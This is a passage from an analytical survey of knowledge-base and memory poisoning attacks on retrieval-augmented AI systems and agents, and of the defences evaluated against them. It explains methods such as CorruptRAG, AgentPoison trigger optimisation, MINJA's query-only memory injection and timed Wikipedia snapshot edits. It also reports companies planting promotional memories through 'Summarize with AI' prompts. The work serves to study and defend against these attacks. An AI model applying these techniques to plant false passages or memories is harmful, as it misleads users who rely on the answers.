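The recursive and agentic systems gave almost the same number of wrong answers, although the attack success rate was much lower for the recursive system. The rates differ because Korn's rate evidently includes most answers that present both the true and the planted answer without choosing, and the agentic system gave many of these while the recursive system gave very few. Such answers are less harmful than wrong ones, since a sole trader who reads "31 January or 31 March" at least knows that she has to check, whereas one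 who reads only "31 March" will file late. The recursive system gave more correct answers overall, but took a median of 79.5 seconds per question, against 11.0 for the agentic system and 6.4 for the standard one.

The debate system almost never gave a wrong answer, but it gave no definite answer to 41 percent of the questions when nobody was attacking. Korn's version differs from the original design and performs worse, so the result is weak evidence about debate in general.

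Korn offers two explanations for the strength of the recursive system. Comparing passages with a program may expose the contradiction, or one false passage may simply count for less among 2,600 than among ten. The experiment cannot distinguish between them. If the second explanation is right, the tax office could get much of the benefit by showing its model more passages.

The comparison also shows that both retrieval and wording make CorruptRAG effective. In the standard system, the search returned the plain false passage for only about 61 percent of the questions and the CorruptRAG text for nearly all. Over all 921 questions, CorruptRAG's success rate was 50 points higher than the plain passage's. Korn attributes 18 of these points to retrieval and 32 to the wording. The agentic system used at least one of the attack's typical expressions, such as "outdated", in 63 percent of its wrong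 answers, compared with 34 percent for the standard system.

### The answering model

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) kept the standard design but tested eight models from four vendors against five attacks. Each attack planted one document of limited length. They used 100 questions from each of the three familiar question sets and kept only those that the system answered correctly without an attack.

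Their own attack names the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. A text planted in the tax office's knowledge base might claim that people often cite 31 January because older guides confused two kinds of return. Mentioning the correct answer had made some PoisonedRAG texts fail, but it helps the attacker when the text also argues that this answer is wrong. Without the denial, the average success rate on Natural Questions fell from 79 to 59 percent.

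The other attacks were AuthChain, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG, a single PoisonedRAG text, and a direct injection phrased like an instruction. The table shows the results on Natural Questions.

| Model | Success, weakest to strongest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50–89% | DenialRAG |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56–88% | DenialRAG |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49–86% | Direct injection |
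| GPT-5-mini | 50–84% | Direct injection |
| GPT-4o | 33–55% | DenialRAG |
| GPT-5.2 | 55–92% | Direct injection |
| GPT-5.5 | 38–76% | CorruptRAG |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 34–60% | CorruptRAG and DenialRAG |

Newer models were not consistently safer. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4o against every attack, and on HotpotQA it gave the direct injection's answer 99 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 resisted that injection better but gave CorruptRAG's answer to 91 percent of the HotpotQA questions, so the ranking of these models can depend on which attack is tested. Results also vary between studies of the same model. Zhang and colleagues measured a success rate of at least 84 percent for CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, while Zhurekbay and colleagues measured 44 percent on Natural Questions. One possible reason is that the second study left out questions the system could not answer correctly even without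 an attack.

Some of these rates may be too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues used the same matching rule as Zou and colleagues, which also counts answers that contain both the true and the planted answer. Such answers can be common. In the search-only test by Nie and colleagues, 88 percent of GPT-4o's answers matched PoisonedRAG's false answer and 33 percent contained the correct one, so at least a fifth contained both. Korn's results support the rate for GPT-5-mini, though. Korn used a language model to judge the meaning of each answer and found the same rate for CorruptRAG over all questions as Zhurekbay and colleagues, 83 percent, with most of those answers wrong rather than a mix of true and false.

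Thornton tested five models on 15 scenarios each, with the planted documents already in the prompt. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained usable attack instructions. GPT-5.3 produced them in 7 scenarios, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in 8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 9 and Llama 4 in 14. With so few scenarios, only Llama 4 stands out. These counts come from an automatic check of words and patterns. A language model that judged the same answers for safety violations ranked the models differently, finding one violation for Claude and five for GPT-5.3.

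RAG Security Bench, a 2025 benchmark of 13 attacks and 7 defences, also found differences between model families. According to Korn, systems built on Claude models resisted much better than others, and planted texts also worked against more advanced designs. Those designs all retrieved passages and then answered, without searching repeatedly as an agent does. On Natural Questions, five of the seven defences reduced CorruptRAG's success by less than 58 points, the difference between Korn's standard and recursive systems, though the two experiments used different models and questions.

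### A false claim spread over several documents

All these attacks put the whole false claim into one text, where a careful reader could find it. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) divided the claim among five short documents. Each has about 120 words, of which only 19 to 29 serve the attack. In the tax office example, one document might describe how traders use the weeks up to the end of March, another might blur the difference between filing and paying, and a third could mention spring filing as common knowledge. Only one of the five is meant to state the false answer openly, and none is allowed to mention the true one.

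The experiment covered 108 configurations, combining two question sets, three search methods, three values of k (the number of passages retrieved), three arrangements of the store and two answering models. Pereira and colleagues used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack's success rate on average. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised it by 7.6 percentage points. Adding a second, clean copy of the store lowered it by 8.4 points, but poisoning the second copy as well raised it again by 11.0 points. gpt-oss-120b was 8.8 points more vulnerable than Llama 4 Scout, partly because it less often refused to answer.

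The number of planted texts explains why the effect of k seemingly contradicts the earlier finding that retrieving more passages weakens PoisonedRAG. With five planted documents, raising k from 2 to 5 makes room for more of them, but raising it from 5 to 50 can add only clean passages.

Pereira and colleagues also report that these documents are harder to spot than those of an earlier, direct attack. However, their own scoring system gives the most points to sentences that state the false answer, and most of the five documents avoid stating it, so their low scores partly result from how the scoring works. The study also does not isolate the effect of the one document that states the answer, so how much the other four contribute is uncertain. Still, a clerk who reviews forum posts one at a time would have little reason to reject any of those four.

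### What the experiments still assume

Some assumptions make the attacker's work easier than in practice. In the question-answering tests, the attacker knows the target question and, for CorruptRAG and DenialRAG, also the correct answer. A real attacker is much less likely to know this for a question about one company's dispute with the tax office than for one about deadlines. Rephrasing the question considerably weakened the older attacks, and real users also add details or ask about two things at once.

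The researchers also put the planted text into the store themselves. Hu and colleagues came closest to testing this step by hiding text in a web page's code, where human visitors would not see it. They present this as a way for site owners to stop others from using their content. A system that had collected the page could answer only 2 of 40 questions about the invented academic described there. But the researchers also arranged the collection, so the test does not show how often a real ingestion program would pick up such a page or remove the hidden text.

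Most of the questions have short factual answers, which are easy to replace. Korn found that questions with short answers (median 15 characters) tended to be vulnerable in all four systems, while those with longer, multi-part answers resisted more often. Many tax questions have longer answers, with conditions and exceptions. However, attacks can also change longer answers. On controversial questions, Confundo raised the share of answers with a negative tone from 6 to 60 percent in a system using Qwen3 8B.

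Other assumptions favour the defender. Korn used only questions for which the search found a correct passage, and Zhurekbay and colleagues used only those that the system answered correctly without an attack. A real attacker could choose a subject that the store covers poorly or not at all. Many of the questions also concern public facts that a model may have learned in training. In addition, the true documents always stay in the store.

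Korn's attacker did not know which kind of system would read the planted text. CorruptRAG was designed for the standard system, and nobody had adapted it to agentic or recursive systems. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, an unadapted attack succeeded 13 percent of the time, while one built for the pipeline succeeded 92 percent of the time. The lower success rates against agentic and recursive systems could rise similarly once someone designs an attack for them.

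## Who may write to the store

Outside an experiment, an attacker first has to get her text into the store. Here, a person has write access if words she writes can end up in the index, whether or not she has an account on the store. The usual definition, permission to change files or database entries, is too narrow for a knowledge store. A member of the tax advisers' forum has write access to the tax office's store, although no administrator granted it. The office can't limit what each writer may do until it knows who all the writers are.

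### What "curated" means

Owners often describe a store as curated, which may mean that someone chose the sources or that someone read every text before it entered the index. Only checking the texts themselves limits whose writing enters the store.

| Store | What someone chose | Whose words reach the index |
|---|---|---|
| Public wiki | The wiki as a source | Anyone who edits a page before ingestion copies it |
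| Support-ticket archive | Which tickets to keep | Every customer who wrote in, and anyone they quoted |
| Synchronised shared drive | Which folders to copy | Everyone who can save a file there, and the authors of files that staff received from outside |
| Assistant's own memory | Rules for what to save | Its users, and the authors of the pages, files and messages it reads for them |

Suppose a taxpayer sends the office a question and mentions that an officer told him by phone that the deadline had moved to 31 March, which is false. The officer who handles the ticket answers the question and closes the ticket without correcting the date. If the ingestion program indexes whole tickets, the false date enters the archive of resolved cases. The office could index only its officers' replies, but it would lose the taxpayers' own wording, which helps the search match later questions.

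An officer may save a consultant's report to a shared drive just to read it later, and synchronisation then makes it a source for the AI system. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, which reports an analysis by the security company Forcepoint, lists shared documents, support tickets, chat messages and email footers as possible routes for planted text.

Someone new can gain control of a website after it has been individually approved. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten image datasets that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so anyone could buy them and change what later downloads would contain. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had used this method. The tax office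 would face the same problem if it approved a charity's advice page and the charity later let its domain lapse.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Wikipedia volunteers often revert vandalism within minutes, but many datasets come from periodic copies of the encyclopedia, called snapshots. If a false edit is on the page when the snapshot program reads it, the snapshot keeps the edit even after a volunteer corrects the live page. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for an attack that exploits this.

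When they did their study, the program copied English Wikipedia on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several processes worked through the articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace, which took nearly a day. The start time was public. An attacker who knows roughly when the program reached article i last time can therefore predict when it will do so again:

$$\hat t_i = t_0 + (t_{i,\mathrm{prev}} - t_{0,\mathrm{prev}})$$

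Here t_0 is when the new snapshot starts, and the two times marked "prev" are when the previous snapshot reached the article and when it started. If the previous snapshot started at 08:00 and reached the article at 14:30, one that starts at 09:00 should reach it at about 15:30. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

The attacker has to edit before the program arrives, but not so early that a volunteer has time to revert the edit. From 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, Carlini and colleagues estimated that about 32 percent of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. They then calculated the share of edits that would reach the snapshot if the attacker made each one at the predicted time plus an adjustment a:

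$$\mathcal{A}(a)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left(1-p_{\mathrm{rev}}(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\mathrm{high}})\right)\left(1-\mathbb{1}[\hat t_i+a>t_i^{\mathrm{low}}]\right)$$

D is the set of articles. The program copied article i at some time between t_i^low and t_i^high. The first factor is the probability that nobody reverts the edit before t_i^high. The second is 1 if the edit comes no later than t_i^low, and 0 otherwise. The best adjustment gives 0.065, the source of the often-quoted figure of 6.5 percent.

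If an attacker made one timed edit to every article, about 6.5 percent of the articles would enter the snapshot with the edit in place. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they expect address bans and rate limits to keep a real attacker well below that share. But they also used cautious bounds and allowed only one attempt per article. Their reversion times come only from edits that were reverted, so a subtle false date that nobody noticed would be more likely to reach the snapshot than the estimate assumes. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable than the English one, and the median was 8.2 percent.

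The study was about training data, but a knowledge store built from the same snapshots would take in the same edits. Bans and rate limits matter less for a store, because an attacker who wants to change one answer may need to edit only one article. Her chances depend mostly on how closely volunteers watch that article. If a snapshot includes the edit, the false passage stays in the store until the owner loads a newer snapshot.

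### When the AI system does the writing

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Many agents save notes for later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes this with two operations:

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t),\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

M_t is the memory after session t, and τ_t is the full record of that session, including the results of tool calls. U is whatever procedure the software uses to turn this record into memories. When a user makes a request x_t, the search ρ retrieves the relevant memories c_t from those left by earlier sessions.

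Because τ_t includes tool results, a web page that the agent reads can become part of its memory, even if whoever wrote the page has no access to the memory software or the user's requests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) built test cases for seven such routes: email, files, scripts, calendars, Slack messages, web pages and add-on skills. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies documents and web pages that make an assistant store a false memory about its user. In the tax office, a document attached to a return might lead an officer's assistant to record that the officer has already verified the sender. The next time this sender writes, the assistant would treat that record as a fact about the officer's work.

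### AgentPoison

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, attacked agents that store past requests with their solutions and retrieve similar ones as examples. Their attacker can insert a few records directly and knows the embedding model. She looks for a trigger, a short phrase x, that makes any request containing it retrieve her records:

$$\min_x\ \mathcal{L}_{uni}(x)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{cpt}(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_{tar}(x)\le\eta_{tar},\ \ \mathcal{L}_{coh}(x)\le\eta_{coh}$$

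L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the embedding space, and L_cpt falls as requests with the trigger move closer to one another. The weight λ balances the two. The constraints require that the planted examples produce the action the attacker wants and that the request still reads naturally. Requests with the trigger therefore land in a separate region of the embedding space, where almost all the nearby records are planted. Requests without the trigger lie elsewhere and get normal answers.

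Chen and colleagues tested attacks on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health records agent, with planted records making up less than 0.1 percent of the store. The paper's summary gives an average attack success rate above 80 percent, but its main text reports that the search retrieved planted records 82 percent of the time and the complete attack succeeded 63 percent of the time. The 63 percent figure is the better guide to possible damage.

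The attack also works only if the trigger phrase appears in the request. An attacker who uses the agent herself can type the phrase, but to harm someone else she has to get it into that person's request.

### MINJA

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) dropped both of these assumptions in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, uses only ordinary queries, but it assumes that all users share one memory. Each record in that memory contains a query and the reasoning the agent used to answer it. The attacker controls only her own queries, so she has to get the agent to generate the harmful reasoning.

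Suppose the tax office's staff share such an agent, and one of them wants questions about company A to return the file of company B. She asks a routine question about A and adds a remark that A's data are now stored under B. The agent's reasoning starts with this redirection, which Dong and colleagues call a bridging step, and the agent saves the reasoning in its memory. She asks again, shortening the remark each time, and the agent retrieves the earlier records as examples and repeats the redirection. Eventually she can leave the remark out, and the memory contains a normal question about A with reasoning that leads to B. When a colleague asks about A, the agent is likely to retrieve that record.

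Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2 percent of the attack queries produced the intended record (injection success), and 76.8 percent of later questions about the victim produced the attacker's reasoning (attack success). Later papers usually cite these results as over 95 percent and over 70 percent. Injection success was above 95 percent in every setting, but attack success ranged from 57 to 99 percent.

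Two of the three agents saved every record. The third, a shopping agent, saved only purchases that satisfied the user, which offers little protection when the user is the attacker. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack unless the attacker took over another user's account.

### Tests under less favourable conditions

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the MINJA attack on a health-records agent. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53 percent with Llama 3.1 8B. With six genuine records already in memory, the rates fell to 6.67 percent and zero.

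Dong and colleagues had also mixed their attack with harmless queries, but none of these concerned the victim, whereas two of the six records used by Sunil and colleagues did. This probably explains much of the difference, because a question about a patient will tend to retrieve genuine records about the same patient. If so, the attack is most dangerous for a patient or company that nobody has asked about before. Unrelated records can also weaken the attack. In Dong and colleagues' tests on one hospital dataset, where questions about different patients look much alike, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9 to 31.1 percent as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. On two other datasets, it stayed above 80 percent.

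Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients and gave the attacker two queries, later four, while Dong and colleagues used 10 or 15. The agent also searched by edit distance, which counts the character edits needed to turn one text into another, instead of by embeddings. The experiment shows that a few relevant records can defeat MINJA, but not how often this would happen in a hospital.

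Many memory systems rewrite or summarise a session before saving it. *MemPoison* (2026) found AgentPoison and MINJA less effective against these systems, because a summary may lose the exact trigger words or part of the reasoning. But the paper presents an attack designed to survive the rewriting. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project by Arora, Menon and Wang, an attacker could get false memories stored and retrieved but had difficulty taking control of an assistant that checked facts with its tools.

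Poisoned memories may also have no visible effect for a long time. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. One of them describes the study in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*. The attacks used chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers and slow drift. Those with triggers or slow drift could pass checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. The simulation doesn't measure how common such attacks are, but it suggests that a test should follow an agent from the moment it saves a memory to the actions it takes afterwards.

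According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты научились скрывать атаку в собственной памяти* (2026), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used indirect prompt injection in a test to alter the session summaries of an Amazon Bedrock agent. The planted instructions carried over into later sessions.

### Companies that try to plant memories

The best evidence of attempts outside the laboratory comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies designed to plant promotional memories. Typically, a website's "Summarize with AI" button opens the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the prompt arrives through the visitor's own account, the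 assistant may save the instruction as the visitor's preference.

All the companies were real businesses, in fields including finance, health and law, and one was a security vendor. Free tools generate such buttons, so adding one takes little technical skill.

These figures count attempts; Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the memory or how many recommendations changed as a result. It demonstrated a successful case with an invented website, but noted that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer worked. The count also leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in the emails Microsoft examined, so it is a poor measure of how common the practice is.

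### Limiting and delaying changes

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its work requires. A clerk who maintains the notes on deadlines should not be able to edit those on penalties, and the assistant that answers taxpayers should not be able to change any notes. Someone has to update these permissions as staff change jobs. Permissions also do little against an attacker who uses a legitimate route, such as a ticket or an ordinary query. Giving each user a separate memory would remove the shared store that MINJA relies on, but staff would no longer benefit from each other's earlier work. Sunil and colleagues give that benefit as the reason for sharing a memory in a hospital.

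Staging means holding new text in a waiting area before indexing it. Carlini and colleagues propose this for Wikipedia snapshots, with only trusted moderators allowed to make corrections during the wait. They estimate that extending the window from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits reverted in time from 50 to 90 percent. This estimate, too, is based on edits that someone eventually reverted. Waiting helps only if someone reads the text in the meantime, and the tax office has no crowd of volunteers to do that. Staging also delays true changes. If an allowance changes overnight, a one-day wait means a day of wrong answers. The office can avoid this by preparing the new note in advance or by allowing urgent exceptions, though an attacker would try to make her change look like one.

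Quarantine keeps a new source out of ordinary answers until the office has watched it for a while. The office might collect a new forum's posts for three months and compare them with its own notes before using any. It would go without the forum's useful posts during that time. A patient attacker can also behave well until the period ends, and an old source can change hands, as with the expired domains. The office would therefore have to quarantine a source again when its owner changes.

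### Approval by people

Under two-person approval, one employee proposes a change and another has to accept it before ingestion. This prevents a dishonest clerk, or a thief with one stolen password, from altering a note alone. Threshold signatures, which require several key holders, can enforce the rule cryptographically. If the office changes 300 notes a month and each second reading takes ten minutes, the readings take 50 hours a month. The office could save time by requiring a second reader only for notes that state dates, amounts or conditions for waivers, but an attacker could then put a false date in an exempt note.

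The second reader also has to notice the problem, and published attack success rates do not show how many planted texts a careful colleague would reject. Some attacks are hard to catch because each item is harmless by itself. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* divided a false claim among five documents, and *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes a similar attack on agents, in which each task and each saved experience looks benign on its own. Gao and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also titled *MemPoison*, find that automatic checks at the time of saving also admit records that become harmful only in combination or when a trigger appears. Showing reviewers each new note next to the existing passages on the same subject would help, but each review would take longer.

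The user is usually the only person available to approve an entry in an assistant's memory. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, recommends requiring explicit authorization for memories and recording their origin and expiry dates. Many assistants already let users view and delete saved memories, but TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* points out that many people never check them. It also describes Forcepoint's proposal that assistants ask the user before saving a memory that contradicts an existing one, and treat payment details and security contacts as high-risk.

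If the assistant asks the user to confirm every memory, users will probably start to approve them without reading. If it asks only about suspicious ones, the system needs a way to identify them. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any query that might carry a risk. On one hospital dataset, it flagged 123 of 135 attack queries but also 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the shopping agent, it raised no false alarms but missed 82 of 135 attacks. A user who has just clicked "Summarize with AI" may also approve a planted memory, believing it is part of what she asked for. She would be more likely to notice if the confirmation request named the website that supplied the text.

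## Filtering and outvoting planted passages

Some planted passages will get past permissions and reviewers, so researchers have also built defences that work after the passages are in the knowledge base. Filtering tries to detect planted passages among the search results and remove them before the model answers. Robust aggregation leaves them in but limits how much a small number of passages can change the answer. It can therefore tolerate a planted passage that looks ordinary, which a filter would miss, but it fails when there are too many planted passages, even crude ones.

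### Filtering by word statistics

PoisonedRAG texts pack words from the question and the false answer into a few lines. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this feature in a filter called FilterRAG. A small language model first answers the question from each retrieved text alone. The filter then measures how densely the text uses words from the question and from that answer:

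$$\text{Freq-Density}(d)=\frac{\sum_{w\in(q\oplus a)\cap d}\mathrm{Freq}(w,d)}{\mathrm{UniqueWords}(d)}$$

Here q is the question, a is the small model's answer and d is the text. The numerator counts occurrences of the shared words in the text, including words with a similar meaning. The denominator is the number of different words in the text. For example, a planted text on the filing deadline with 25 different words and 12 matches scores 0.48, while a guidance note with 200 different words and 24 matches scores 0.12. At the default threshold of 0.2, the filter drops the planted text and keeps the note.

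With GPT-3.5, FilterRAG lowered the attack success rate from 88 to 3 percent on Natural Questions, from 94 to 8 percent on HotpotQA and from 82 to 9 percent on MS-MARCO. On HotpotQA, the system gave the attacker's answer 8 percent of the time even without poison, so little further reduction was possible. The filter also discarded some legitimate texts. On Natural Questions, the system answered 76 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 83 percent when the store was clean.

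Synonyms can defeat the filter if it counts only exact matches. With exact matching, the attack success rate on MS-MARCO with GPT-4 was 26 percent instead of 9. Looser matching catches more synonyms but also makes clean texts look suspicious, and at the loosest setting only half of the answers were correct. A legitimate list of frequently asked questions might be the most likely to look suspicious, because each entry repeats the taxpayer's question and answers it in one line. The test was also favourable to the filter. Edemacu and colleagues used only PoisonedRAG and always retrieved two planted and two clean texts, and the model needed two of the four.

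### Clustering and the model's own knowledge

*TrustRAG* (2025) first looks for planted texts that resemble one another. An attacker who writes five texts for the same question tends to produce five similar embeddings. The defence splits the embeddings of the retrieved passages into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method, and checks for a suspiciously dense group. A single planted passage doesn't form such a group, so a second stage compares the passages with information the model learned in training.

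*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested TrustRAG with one planted passage among ten. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TrustRAG lowered the attack success rate from 38 to 9 percent and raised the share of correct answers from 56 to 80 percent.

The second stage is weakest on facts that have changed since the model was trained, where the store is most useful. If an allowance changed last month, the model's training supports the old figure, and the defence may accept a planted passage that repeats it. Clustering alone is not always enough either. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) switched off the check against the model's knowledge and planted five passages per question. TrustRAG then held the attack success rate to 2 percent on Natural Questions but only to 20 percent on MS-MARCO. A dense cluster can also consist of legitimate passages, for example if the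 tax office prints the same deadline in five leaflets.

### Reading the model's activations

As a language model reads a prompt, it computes large sets of numbers, called activations, in each of its layers. RevPRAG, a detector by Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), uses the activations at the last token of the prompt to label an answer "correct" or "poisoned". A small neural network, trained on labelled examples, converts these activations into a vector. The detector then finds the closest of 100 stored examples and gives the new answer the same label.

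Across three question sets and five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the detector caught 97 to 99.9 percent of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1 to 7 percent of the correct ones. When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than true ones. If the tax office's assistant answers 10,000 questions and a planted passage changes 10 of the answers, a detector that catches 98 percent and wrongly flags 1 percent will raise about 10 true alarms and 100 false ones.

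RevPRAG needs the model's activations, so it can't protect an office that rents its model through an interface that hides them. It also flags an answer without identifying the passage behind it or supplying a better answer. The experiments compared correct answers drawn from accurate passages with the attacker's answers drawn from planted ones, so they don't show how the detector would label an honest error, such as a clerk's mistyped month. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their code may help attackers adapt.

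### Isolating passages and combining the answers

RobustRAG makes no attempt to identify the planted passage. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, designed it to work as follows:

1. The system divides the k retrieved passages into separate groups. A group may contain a single passage.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
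3. A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a keyword within one answer does not raise its count.
4. The program discards keywords with low counts. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

A second version combines the answers while the model is writing them. For each token, every group yields a list of probabilities, and the system chooses from the combined lists. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, each group's influence is limited.

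Isolation is well suited to defending against single-document attacks such as CorruptRAG. Because the model reads each passage separately, a planted claim that the January deadline has lapsed can mislead it when it reads that passage, but not when it reads the true notes.

A simple vote shows how much protection this gives. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages about the sole trader's deadline and answers from each one separately. Eight answers give 31 January, one gives 31 March because of a typing error, and one gives no date. An attacker then replaces passages that supported 31 January with ones that support 31 March.

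| Passages replaced | Votes for 31 January | Votes for 31 March | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 31 January |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 31 January |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 31 January |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 31 January |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 31 March |

Each replacement takes a vote from the leader and gives one to the runner-up, so the lead shrinks by two. If the leader starts with n₁ votes and the runner-up with n₂, the leader is certain to survive k′ corrupted passages when

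$$n_1-k' > n_2+k',\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n_1-n_2>2k'.$$

The lead in the example is 7, which exceeds 2 × 3 but not 2 × 4, so the correct answer is guaranteed to survive three planted passages but not four. This limit assumes the worst case, in which the attacker chooses which passages drop out of the top ten. An attacker who can only add passages does not have that choice. If four planted passages displace the one without a date, the one with the typing error and two correct ones, 31 January still wins by six votes to four.

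Xiang and colleagues' certificates do not simply compare two vote totals. They give a lower bound τ on the quality of the final answer:

$$M(r',a)\ge\tau\quad\text{for every } r'\in\mathcal{R}'$$

M scores an answer r′ against the reference answer a, and ℛ′ contains every answer the defended system could give after an attacker inserts k′ passages of any content at any rank. The bound must therefore also cover the last step, where the model could write a wrong answer from the right keywords. Computing the bound requires the reference answer, so researchers can certify a system's accuracy on a test set, but the tax office can't certify an answer unless it already knows the correct one.

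On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38 percent, which holds even against attackers who know the whole defence. An undefended system answered 69 percent correctly without an attack and had a certified accuracy of zero. In tests with existing attacks, RobustRAG lowered the attacks' success rates from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

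Isolating passages lowers accuracy when an answer depends on several of them. A taxpayer who asks which form she needs after hiring her first employee may need one note on the relief and another on the form. Quan and colleagues found that, without an attack, RobustRAG answered 55 to 57 percent of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 71 to 76 percent for an undefended system. Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version with a strict counting rule, which held the attack success rate on HotpotQA to 1 percent, but only 5 percent of its answers were correct. Larger groups would let the model combine more passages, but one planted passage could then corrupt the whole group's answer.

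### When honest passages are outnumbered

Voting works only if honest passages outnumber planted ones among those retrieved, however many honest passages the store holds. Xiang and colleagues set a stricter condition, counting only honest passages that contain useful information. For example, an accurate note on paying in instalments would not help outvote a passage that gives a false filing date.

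This premise can fail without a large attack. Suppose the tax office introduces a new relief and publishes a single note about it. One planted passage ties the vote, and a second wins it, even if the other eight retrieved passages are honest notes on related subjects. The same happens if an insider deletes all but one of the true notes. HotpotQA questions are also vulnerable, because their evidence is spread over several passages. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports tests in which the search returned five passages per question, including any planted ones. With one passage planted per question, only 21 of 100 questions still had all their marked evidence among the results, and 22 had none.

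An attacker can more easily plant a majority of the retrieved passages when the store is small and the system retrieves only a few. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, attacked a store of 60 rules for controlling military drones and robots, from which the system retrieved three at a time. They wrote false rules to resemble the average command instead of a particular one. When they planted one such rule, it reached the model for 17 of 20 commands. When they planted five, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were false.

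Filters that look for outliers can depend on the same premise. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that block an answer when the retrieved passages' similarity scores are unusually uneven. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, two of these detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's target. With five, they caught none of the 96 such answers, because all five retrieved passages were planted and there were no legitimate passages to contrast with them.

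A majority can also be wrong when there is no attacker. If eight old notes give last year's allowance and one new note gives the current figure, voting selects the old figure and discards the office's correction.

### Certified methods that keep whole passages

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keyword count with a search for passages that agree. The model again answers from each passage alone, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The defence then draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers conflict. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them and gives the answering model the full text of those passages together, so the model can again combine facts from them.

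If two sets are equally large, the defence prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if passages 1, 2 and 3 agree with one another, and so do 1, 2 and 5, it keeps 1, 2 and 3. When the new relief has one true note and one planted passage, the defence therefore picks the true note only if it ranks higher. Shen and colleagues have web search in mind, where search companies have spent decades making high ranks hard to manipulate. In the tax office's embedding search, an attacker can raise a passage's rank by copying the question into it. In the RobustRAG paper, three of the same researchers had declined to rely on rank for this reason. A weight based on a passage's source might be harder to forge, if the office could verify the source.

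With a perfect contradiction checker, ReliabilityRAG keeps exactly the honest passages whenever planted ones make up less than half of those retrieved. With an imperfect checker, the guarantee is weaker. If at most one fifth of the passages are planted, the probability of keeping a planted one shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved passages grows. This guarantee also requires that, among m honest passages, the chance of a false contradiction between any two be below μ/m, where μ is less than one half. With ten passages, two of them planted, that chance must be below 6.25 percent. With twenty passages, four of them planted, it must be below about 3.1 percent.

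The checker used by Shen and colleagues is about 91 percent accurate on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one. These tests measure a broader task than spotting contradictions, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they give little reason to assume the theorem's conditions hold. The theorem also assumes that honest answers contradict planted ones. An honest passage that yields no date contradicts neither 31 January nor 31 March, so it can end up in the same set as a planted passage.

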